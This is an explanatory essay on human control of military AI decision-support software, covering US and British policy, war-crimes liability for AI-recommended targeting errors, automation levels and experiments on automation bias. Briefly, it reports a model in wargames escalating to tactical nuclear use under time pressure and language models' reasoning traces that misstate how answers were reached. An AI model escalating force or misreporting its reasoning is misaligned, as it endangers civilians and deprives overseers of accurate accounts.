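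The directive's wording largely supports them. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a console ashore does not fire weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets "that have been selected by an operator". The definition mostly doesn't address how the operator selected the target. The exception is software that is part of the weapon, because the directive lists finding, cueing and prioritising targets among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. The directive therefore covers a targeting aid inside a missile launcher, but probably not the same code running in a headquarters.

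Read literally, the 2012 version's definition of an "unintended engagement" may also fail to cover recommendation errors. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it defined the term as force that damages people or objects operators did not intend to target. But a commander who approves a strike on a mislabelled fishing boat does intend to hit that boat, and is wrong only about what it is.

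The law of war still applies to an attack, whichever software recommended it, and Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. But decision support has no equivalent of the directive's specific requirements for weapons, such as testing under realistic conditions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to add such requirements.

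Others would close the gap by changing what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the existing definitions instead. The CSIS approach closes the gap most directly for targeting software, but a tool that schedules ammunition would be hard to call a weapon system, so some decision-support software would fall outside the definition under either approach.

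### An overdue revision and a bill in Congress

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. One of its aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing, worried that a fast revision could shorten testing or limit human judgment over the use of force. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been published by early December.

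A new version may not close the gap. A summary in Small Wars Journal describes the update as a way to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The memorandum makes commanders at every level "personally accountable" for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance by AI, but it does not list targeting errors.

Congress may do more. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with sections on military AI and autonomous weapons. As Liang describes it, the systems it covers would have to let humans supervise and intervene, and would have to record "target selection data and logic". The bill would also have the Pentagon run a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the office that would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

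The Senate draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that another senator had proposed. A language model could still help choose what a nuclear weapon would hit. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill by mid-October and the Senate's had cleared committee, so these are still proposals.

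### British policy and the UN talks

British policy has a wider scope. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout defence, including decision support, and requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. A 2022 policy requires that human responsibility for AI systems be clearly established. Müller and colleagues see the 2024 directive as a promising early step, but cite a critic who called it "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and found meaningful human control missing from it. The criticism is fair if one wants firm limits on what AI may recommend, but a process that produces names and documents is still useful for tracing a mistake.

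Like the American directive, the UN talks concern weapons. A group of governmental experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. Its latest mandate ran to a review conference in November 2026. In 2019 the group adopted the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It has also received proposals to reduce automation bias among operators. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only advises, unless states defined the weapons very broadly.

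A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, outside the UN, covers decision support. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't binding. Müller and colleagues also object that it doesn't distinguish AI used to decide whether to go to war from AI used during a war.

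### Tracing one approved error

Suppose the software labels a fishing boat as the armed boat. The lieutenant accepts the label, the commander orders the helicopter to attack, and four fishermen die.

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The commander meant to hit this boat but believed it was an armed vessel. A mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it removes the mental element of the crime (the required intent and knowledge), and an honest mistake about who was aboard does so. The statute doesn't explicitly require the mistake to be reasonable. Some national laws do, and even where they don't, it is hard to convince a court that a wildly unreasonable belief was honest.

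The same goes for excessive harm. The crime is to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who believed the software's casualty estimate when it was far too low didn't have that knowledge.

The commander's legal position gets worse with every warning. Suppose an engineer had reported that the classifier confuses boats in rain, it was raining, and nobody asked the helicopter crew to look. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. ICC judges have generally required the accused to have been close to certain of the result, so they might acquit this commander even if the tribunal's standard would support a conviction.

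Militaries usually handle ordinary carelessness through their own disciplinary systems. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty. The lieutenant who never opened the image could face that charge more easily than a war crimes trial.

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The lieutenant made an honest mistake, and software can't commit a crime. The doctrine could apply to a general who hears that crews are knowingly bombing doubtful targets and does nothing. A commander who personally orders the strike answers for that decision directly.

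A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation for violations where the case demands it. The fishermen's families would still need to show a violation. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, not a correct result, so a state that checked properly and still got it wrong may have broken no rule. The families' case would be much stronger if the state deployed a classifier that its own engineers knew failed in rain, and gave crews no time to check. Finding a court that can hear such a case is often harder than arguing it.

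### Does AI open a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict or control. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) extend the worry to battle management software. They write that using AI for value judgements could create a gap between legal and moral responsibility. They also fear a "moral buffer", which lets people feel less responsible for what a machine helped them do.

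The opposing view is that the law already assigns the duties. The ICRC maintains that individuals and parties to a conflict remain responsible for the effects of any software they use, and that nobody can transfer a legal judgement to a computer program. Responsibility seems easier to assign for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because a person has approved each action.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake made without AI. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

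This case involved serious harm, a decision with a reasonable-looking basis and, on this account, nothing that resembles a crime. Wars have always produced such cases. If software had combined the same reports into one high-confidence label, the law would have treated the officer in much the same way. So AI does not create a wholly new gap in the law, at least when it is used for decision support. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

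AI can still widen the old gap, mainly by dividing knowledge among more people. Ramos knew his snipers and what each had reported. In the fishing boat case, the developer knows how often the classifier fails, the integrator knows which database is out of date, and the commander knows what is at stake that night. Each may have acted reasonably on what they knew. Criminal law requires intent and knowledge in a single person, and here no one has enough of either. The ICRC concedes that decision-support systems may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility.

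A system's good record also makes relying on it look reasonable. If it has been right 500 times, an officer who trusts it the 501st time has a decent defence. The person who could have known better is whoever decided to use it in untested conditions, and that decision may be recorded in a procurement file from a year earlier. The duties exist, as the ICRC says, but the evidence needed to enforce them is often missing.

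### When blame settles on the lieutenant

In a 2025 preprint, Müller and colleagues observe that people commonly blame either "design faults" or "user error" when such systems go wrong. The lieutenant is the obvious user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame in a way that protects the system and the people who built it.

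The lieutenant clicked "accept", but headquarters chose the confidence threshold, the integrator decided not to show the age of the image on the screen, and the commander wanted an answer within a minute. An investigator who starts from the click will always find a human error. These decisions don't excuse a lieutenant who had a clear image and ten minutes to examine it but never looked. A fair investigator would ask what the lieutenant could see, how long there was to look, and whether anyone in that job had ever rejected a recommendation without getting in trouble with superiors.

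### Names, logs and legal reviews

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This wouldn't change the criminal law, since designating someone doesn't establish that they had criminal intent. But it would give an inquiry somewhere to start, and people tend to ask more questions before a decision when they expect to have to explain it later.

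Naming the lieutenant as the responsible person could also mean that the Pentagon has only chosen in advance whom to blame, even if the lieutenant had little control over the system. The named person therefore needs the power to refuse the plan, demand more time and stop using the software. It would also help to name the officer who approved the software's weights and thresholds, because the person who orders a strike usually had no say in them.

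The memo would also have operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. That is hard to reconcile with the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The Army would have to lower the goal or accept less careful review. If operators don't have time to follow a rule, it mostly creates evidence that can be used against them.

Logs look like the most useful of these proposals, because missing evidence is a large part of the problem. The memo calls for logs and for preserved "reasoning traces", the text in which a language model works through a problem. These traces can be fluent but wrong about how the model reached its answer, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon make faithful traces a condition of purchase, though it isn't clear that vendors can deliver them. Simpler records are more dependable: the input data with their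 times, the model version, the weights, the options that the filter removed, what the operator saw and for how long, and who approved. An investigator could use these records to establish in an afternoon that the tug disappeared from the list because of Tuesday's database entry.

A log of recommendations shows an error only if somebody also records what the attack hit. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the software will seem to make fewer errors than it does. The Senate committee's repository would help in the United States, particularly with near misses, which let investigators find a fault before it kills anyone.

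Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose mandatory legal reviews of AI decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare". The phrase comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method. Müller and colleagues say the article should arguably cover AI systems that inform decisions to go to war. They add that such a review can't be conclusive, because nobody can fully predict how the system will behave.

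A review could still settle narrower questions, such as whether the system excludes options that violate legal limits or treats those limits as factors that speed can outweigh, and whether the screen shows an operator enough to verify a target. The review would also have to be repeated when the system changes. Lawyers who approved Maven with Claude in it would need to review it again once another company's model replaced Claude.

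## How can the decision be divided between operator and machine?

A rule that a person must give the order leaves open how much of the choosing the software has already done. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scale for this in 1978, in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Its best-known version comes from the 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that also set out the four stages. The ten levels are roughly these:

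1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
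10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Military writers more often talk about loops. In The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a human is "in the loop" if the system can apply force only with human authorization, "on the loop" if the system can act without authorization but a supervisor can override it, and "out of the loop" if nobody authorizes, supervises or intervenes. Level 6 matches "on the loop". Levels 2 to 5 all keep a human "in the loop", but the human's job ranges from choosing among a full set of options to clicking "approve".

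The scale covers choosing and acting, so software that only builds a picture of the situation is rated level 1, however much analysis it does. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by rating each of the four stages separately.

### One frigate, seven arrangements

This version of the frigate case has two hidden faults. The software marks a fishing boat as a probable armed boat. The database also lists a tug as under repair when it has left the yard, and a tow into port would be the best plan. The fishing boat is three hours away and the destroyer needs two hours to arrive, so the commander has one hour to send the destroyer. When the software acts, it only transmits orders to ships and does not fire weapons.

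| Arrangement | Who can add an option | Who can refuse | If nobody responds | Error most likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only describes | Staff | Commander, once the staff have a plan | Nothing happens | The false label |
| Software offers unranked options | Software and staff | Lieutenant and commander | No orders go out | The missing tug |
| Software recommends one | Software, or staff if they start again | Lieutenant and commander | No orders go out | The missing tug, or badly chosen weights |
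| Software acts after approval | Software | Whoever has the approve button | No orders go out | A bad plan that someone approves at a glance |
| Software acts unless vetoed | Software | Whoever has the veto, until time runs out | The destroyer leaves the convoy | A bad plan that nobody read |
| Staff plan first, software criticises | Staff | Commander; the software can only object | Nothing happens | A flaw that both staff and software miss |
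| Authority changes with time and stakes | Depends on the mode | Depends on the mode | Depends on the mode | A wrong estimate that selects the wrong mode |

If the software only describes the situation, the staff have to write the plans. At the pace of the crews in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, they could make three attempts in the hour. But no filter removes the tug before they start, so an officer who saw it sail that morning can propose it. The false label is harder to work around, because the staff will write every plan as if the boat were armed.

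Even an unranked list isn't neutral, because one option has to come first on the screen. Some of the Air Force's tools also produced about 300 plans per problem, more than anyone can read in an hour. Software that shows three of them has scored or filtered the rest, so a list without numbers may still have been ranked out of the operator's sight. The three plans shown could also all be versions of sending the destroyer. Designers could do better by shuffling the order and choosing plans that differ in kind, such as sending a ship, sending an aircraft and arranging a tow.

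A recommendation and a plan awaiting approval look almost the same on the screen, but they leave people different amounts of work. Suppose a lieutenant has an hour to act, and the machine proposes taking a destroyer off convoy escort. If this is only a recommendation, somebody still has to write the destroyer's orders and tell the convoy that its escort is leaving, which is tedious but gives several people a chance to object. Approving a plan issues the orders and notifies the convoy with one click. The lieutenant may formally refuse in both cases, but if the only plan appears fifty minutes into the hour, refusing it leaves ten minutes to find another.

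With a veto, the machine's choice goes ahead unless the operator objects. If the lieutenant is on another call or the link to the console fails, the destroyer leaves anyway. This can still be the right default when acting late is worse than acting wrongly. Suppose that sending the destroyer needlessly does a third as much harm as failing to send it when the frigate needs it. Sending it by default then does less harm on average if the warning is right more than a quarter of the time. If a needless action is instead nine times as harmful as a missed one, which is more plausible for an attack, the warning has to be right more than 90% of the time to justify acting by default. Sending a ship by default is also easier to justify because the ship can turn around.

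### Letting the staff plan first

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no obvious place for software that looks for faults in a plan once a human has made it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) suggest a similar role for AI, which could flag logical fallacies, challenge assumptions and expose blind spots. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which a peer who questioned an authority's orders could lead participants to stop obeying them. An AI adviser might have a similar effect by asking troops whether they are sure.

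In the frigate case, the staff propose the tow and the software flags the tug as under repair. The lieutenant phones the yard and learns that it isn't. The database entry is still wrong, but now it produces a warning that somebody can check. When the software plans first, the same entry rules out the tug before anyone sees the option. This seems a good reason to let people plan first when there is time.

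Using the machine as a critic has drawbacks. It works from the same picture as everyone else, including the false label that marks the approaching boat as armed. It may therefore object that a slow tow is too dangerous, and the staff may drop the best plan. If it raises no objection, they may take that as an endorsement. The staff would also soon stop reading a critic that objected to everything. Their own first idea may shape everything that follows, which is a problem if the idea is poor.

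But planning first keeps people in practice. French and Lindsay compare this to celestial navigation, which the US Naval Academy dropped from its requirements and later restored. Sailors who can navigate by the stars have a backup if GPS fails and are more likely to notice when it is wrong. A staff that only reviews machine-made plans may lose the ability to recognize a bad one.

### Changing the arrangement with time and stakes

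A headquarters could also use several of these arrangements and set rules for switching between them. For example, the staff could plan first when they have more than thirty minutes, and the software could recommend an option for the commander's approval when they have less. The rules could also let unarmed ship movements go ahead unless somebody vetoes them, but require approval for any use of force.

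A short deadline is a reason to delegate more to the machine, but the prospect of many deaths is a reason to delegate less, and a nuclear crisis could involve both. One of the models in Payne's wargames used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline, so a rule that gives software more authority under time pressure may give it that authority when its advice is worst.

The system can also switch modes by mistake. Suppose a bad radar plot leads the software to estimate the boat's speed at 60 knots instead of 20. The estimated time available would fall from three hours to one, and the system might move to a faster mode with less human review. The same sensor error would then both produce a bad recommendation and weaken the human check on it. An opponent could try to cause this with a decoy. Having a person confirm each switch towards more automation would help, if there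 is time, as would showing the current mode prominently on the screen.

### The case for AI as an option generator

French and Lindsay's main proposal is that AI should generate options for people and never decide. They would also forbid it from presenting only one course of action, because a lone option becomes "the voice of authority". This rules out level 4 and above on the scale.

They argue that people defer to computers too readily, and that soldiers who stop making ethical decisions get worse at them. They also argue that leaving the decision to people keeps those people responsible for it. On strategy, they argue that automated systems are predictable and vulnerable to hacking, and that human opponents can surprise these systems. They think options are useful because combat stress narrows attention and makes people see only two choices when there are more, and a list of reasonable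 plans can show them the others.

They illustrate the possible benefit with Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in November 2005. According to an analysis they cite, the Marines missed visual cues, such as a car riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. Software could have reported that the car was civilian and not heavily loaded, and left the Marines to decide what to do.

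A designer can satisfy the ban on single options by adding two hopeless plans to the favourite, which leaves the commander with three options but little choice. The tug would also be missing from a list of three, as it was from a list of one. For the rule to have much effect, each alternative has to be good enough that an informed commander might pick it.

French and Lindsay also suggest a message that would warn troops of likely civilians, remind them that the rules prohibit firing unless fired upon, and add that there is no incoming fire. This is hard to reconcile with their view that interpreting the rules must be left to people, since the message applies the rules to the facts and points to one answer. One could defend the exception by arguing that a mistaken warning against firing usually does less harm than a mistaken order to fire. But that depends on the situation, and soldiers who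 hold fire because people were wrongly labeled as civilians can die.

### Where people are too slow

Some decisions leave no time to read a list of options. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 24 kilometres from a ship arrives in 80 seconds, and the interceptor's flight takes up much of that time. If the software must wait for a person to compare options, the crew may lose the ship.

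*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for firmer limits on military AI, grants that there is a serious case for autonomy because AI handles information at a speed and scale no human team can match. But it contrasts air defence, where the task is tightly bounded, with ground operations and cities. It also warns that people who supervise from "on the loop" end up as rubber stamps.

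In air defence, a person can make much of the decision in advance. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic mode has judged that anything in the area flying at the ship above a set speed is probably a missile. That judgement holds only while conditions in the area stay the same. Even in air defence, Patriot and Aegis crews have mistakenly shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. On a city street, far more kinds of object look alike, and a judgement made an hour ago is much less reliable.

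Defenders of military AI also cite speed to justify systems with much longer deadlines. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that wider use of Maven had helped cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in US Central Command's area "from weeks to hours". Ten more minutes of checking would not undo that gain for any one target, but across 1,000 targets it would add about 167 hours of work. A commander can deal with this shortage of people by adding staff or attacking fewer targets, but neither would help against the missile.

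Deciding faster isn't always an advantage. French and Lindsay cite critics of Boyd's OODA loop who think it suits air-to-air combat better than fighting in cities, where many levels of command decide at once and a quick bad decision can be worse than a delayed one.

### Does the person decide, or the person and the machine together?

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and colleagues argue that agency, the capacity to make choices and act on them, is distributed between people and machines rather than held by one or the other. A commander who picks the destroyer exercises agency, but the software has influenced what the commander noticed, what seemed urgent and which plans seemed possible. The people who built and configured the software also share in the decision.

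The National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* describes a similar change over time. When AI serves only as an analytic tool, human judgement is "active, visible, and attributable". As the system becomes more autonomous, it filters more of the information and structures more of the decision before a person gets involved. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems used for targeting affect the human role in those decisions.

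This account fits the frigate case well. Investigators who ask only who ordered the destroyer to sail will name the commander and never consider the tug. Asking what shaped the choice leads them to the database and whoever wrote the filter. But people may hear "distributed agency" as "distributed blame", and any blame assigned to the software falls on nobody. One can avoid this by using the idea to explain how a decision came about while still assigning legal duties to people.

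Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. NOTUS reported his remark in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, an article about AI in the war with Iran.

Wittman may well be right, but a human is in the loop both when a staff spends all afternoon writing its own plans and when an officer clicks "approve" every 72 seconds. Assurances to Congress would be more informative if they included which arrangement the military uses, how long people have to decide and how often they refuse to approve a plan.

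The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill that two Democrats and a Republican introduced in July, goes somewhat further. It applies to AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons, so it may cover some of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force and, for intentionally lethal uses, to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" suggests that oversight alone could be enough, so level 6 might comply, since a person with limited time to veto an action arguably provides oversight.

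For five years, the bill would also require someone to verify each target against a second source, which must be a non-AI source according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If the commander were considering an attack on the approaching boat, this could save the fishermen, since a helicopter crew could look at it. It wouldn't help with the tug, because a second source can confirm what a target is without revealing that a better plan exists. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a commentary on the bill, says that the bill raises the right question but that the answer can't be reduced to "who clicks last".

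### Is approval still a decision when the alternatives are gone?

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing was apparently the one that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The announcement listed five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a software vendor, so the people who run these systems had no chance to explain how their reviews work.

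The two groups had made related arguments in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that life-and-death decisions must not become "de facto automated", which can happen even when a person formally approves each one. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. That would presumably rule out both software that only describes and software that recommends, so the call makes most sense to someone who thinks no arrangement can preserve human judgement at the speed and scale armed forces want.

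Oliverio's headline is about speed, and more time does help with some errors. Given an hour instead of a minute, the lieutenant could request a new image and discover that the supposedly armed boat is a fishing boat. But studying the destroyer plan for an hour wouldn't restore the tug option, which the software removed. The lieutenant could check the fuel, the route and the convoy's risk, find them all correct, and still approve the worse plan.

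If the filter wrongly removes the best plan 5% of the time, a commander who always picks the best plan on the list will still miss the best one available 5% of the time. More careful approval can't lower that figure unless it includes checking the plans the filter removed. If the software cuts 300 plans to three, it rejects 297 and the commander rejects two. That comparison exaggerates the machine's influence, since many of the 297 will be unworkable or nearly identical, but the rejected plans may still include the tow.

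Approval can still be a real decision in such cases. Refusing to send the destroyer matters a great deal to the convoy, and refusing an attack may save lives. But the commander is deciding only whether to accept this plan, not what to do. To decide what to do, the commander needs to be able to see the removed plans, add a new one and refuse without leaving the frigate undefended. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the two congressional armed services committees, calls for whoever approves to have enough time and information for "genuine judgment". In the frigate case, the commander would have to be told about the tug.

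### Human staffs narrow the choices too

Commanders have never chosen from every possible plan. In the US Army's planning process, a staff normally develops a few courses of action, compares them against criteria and recommends one. Officers leave out plans they didn't think of or know the commander dislikes. Some staffs pad the list with weak alternatives so that their favourite wins. If approving a staff's recommendation counts as a decision, it seems inconsistent to say that approving software's recommendation does not.

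The reply is right that narrowing a list doesn't by itself take the decision away from a commander. Its comparison with a human staff is also fair, because the staff could have read the same database and left out the tug for the same reason.

But a commander can ask a staff officer, "What about a tow?" and learn that the officer relied on an entry from Tuesday. The officer may also volunteer doubts, or may have seen the tug that morning and know something about it that isn't in any database. After a year together, the commander knows which officer is too cautious about fuel. An overnight update can change how software behaves, so what the commander has learned about it may no longer apply.

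In some respects, software could be easier to question than a staff. It can list every plan it removed, with the reason, and rerun the ranking with different weights in seconds. No staff could do that for 300 plans, and an officer may be reluctant to admit why a plan was dropped. But the designers have to build these functions in, and the commander needs time to use them.

The comparison is weakest when many headquarters use the same software. Different human staffs make different mistakes, so a neighbouring headquarters that looked at the problem afresh might well have suggested the tug. If both headquarters run the same filter on the same database, the second will produce the same list as the first.

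## How often do people miss a bad machine recommendation, and why?

The number of bad recommendations that get past a human reviewer depends on how many the software makes and what share of them the reviewer catches:

undetected errors = N × e × (1 − d)

In an invented example, a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The staff catch 60% of the errors, so 20 get through. The developers then improve the software until only 20 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the staff still caught 60% of the errors, 8 would get through. But they have come to trust the software and now catch only 20%, so 16 get through. A 60% drop in the software's errors has therefore reduced the number that people act on by only 20%.

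A smaller improvement could leave the headquarters worse off. If the error rate fell to 4% and the catch rate to 20%, 32 errors would get through.

The formula leaves out correct recommendations that people reject. A staff could catch every error by rejecting everything, but that would make the software useless. A staff that wrongly rejects 10% of the 950 correct recommendations in the first example loses 95 of them. The formula also treats d as a single number, though the same staff might nearly always notice a ship without enough fuel and almost never notice a missing tug. Both e and d can also get worse at the same time, since rain that makes the classifier less accurate also makes the image harder for the lieutenant to read.

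The Air Force's published DASH accounts don't report how often people miss bad recommendations, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories. *The extended hollowed mind* (2025) proposes measuring this with planted errors and recording how long users spend checking.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report what they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

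Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile by comparing the wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they saw advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and as coming from an adviser that was either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

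The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for civilians.

Those denominators include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore also ran a regression on the 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. It predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These rates are roughly double the earlier ones because the AI was wrong in about half the trials. They are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often people follow the machine when it is wrong.

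Even these rates leave out some failures. The task had only two possible answers, so if a participant had already misidentified the aircraft, bad advice confirmed the mistake. The study doesn't count this as automation bias because the participant didn't switch answers, but in a headquarters the mistake would still go uncorrected.

Kahn and colleagues also classified 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as rejections of correct advice. The difference was not significant, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice apparently didn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

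The 45% probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The paper describes selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the number analysed (516). The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

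The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing. Labelling the adviser "AI" or "human analyst" made little difference. The researchers randomised the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the testing label as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and responding to evidence of testing is sensible, but a vendor's unfounded assurance might sway an operator in the same way.

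Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. Two other differences between the groups could also explain it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to defer to the AI. The regression adjusts for this, though perhaps not fully. The surveys were also three years apart, and in that time many people used a chatbot for the first time and saw it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but deciding whether to trust an AI may depend on it.

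The cadets were also students who spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, unlike officers who have worked with one system for months and seen it get hundreds of cases right. The experiment tested only wrong advice and gave nobody the chance to notice an aircraft that the AI had failed to flag, so it provides no evidence about missed alerts.

### When people can't see the answer for themselves

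People followed an unreliable machine far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

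In the laboratory experiment, the 135 participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the online experiment, the 423 participants reversed their answer 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. A plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, which is closer to what an officer would see, still changed people's minds 65.1% of the time.

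These rates aren't comparable with the 8.3% from West Point because Holbrook and colleagues counted every reversal after a disagreement, including those where the robot happened to be right. Their participants also had to rely on memory and received no feedback that might have revealed the robot's errors. Those who reversed had been less sure at first, with confidence of about 49 out of 100 in the laboratory experiment, compared with 66 for those who didn't reverse. Deferring when unsure is reasonable if the adviser is any good, but participants trusted the robot too much even though it had told them it could be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for tests with military and police personnel.

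Still, judging from the contrast with West Point, people seem to resist bad advice fairly well when the evidence is in front of them and poorly when it isn't. A lieutenant with a sharp image of the approaching boat is in the cadets' position, but one who has to judge whether the boat's crew intends to attack is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

Holbrook's experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people deferred to AI in particular or to advice in general. Pearson, Dror and colleagues tested this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) by asking 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Participants received guidance attributed to either an AI or people, and half of it was wrong. On average, their answers matched the wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40 faces when it was attributed to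 an AI and on 16.7 when it was attributed to people, which was not a significant difference.

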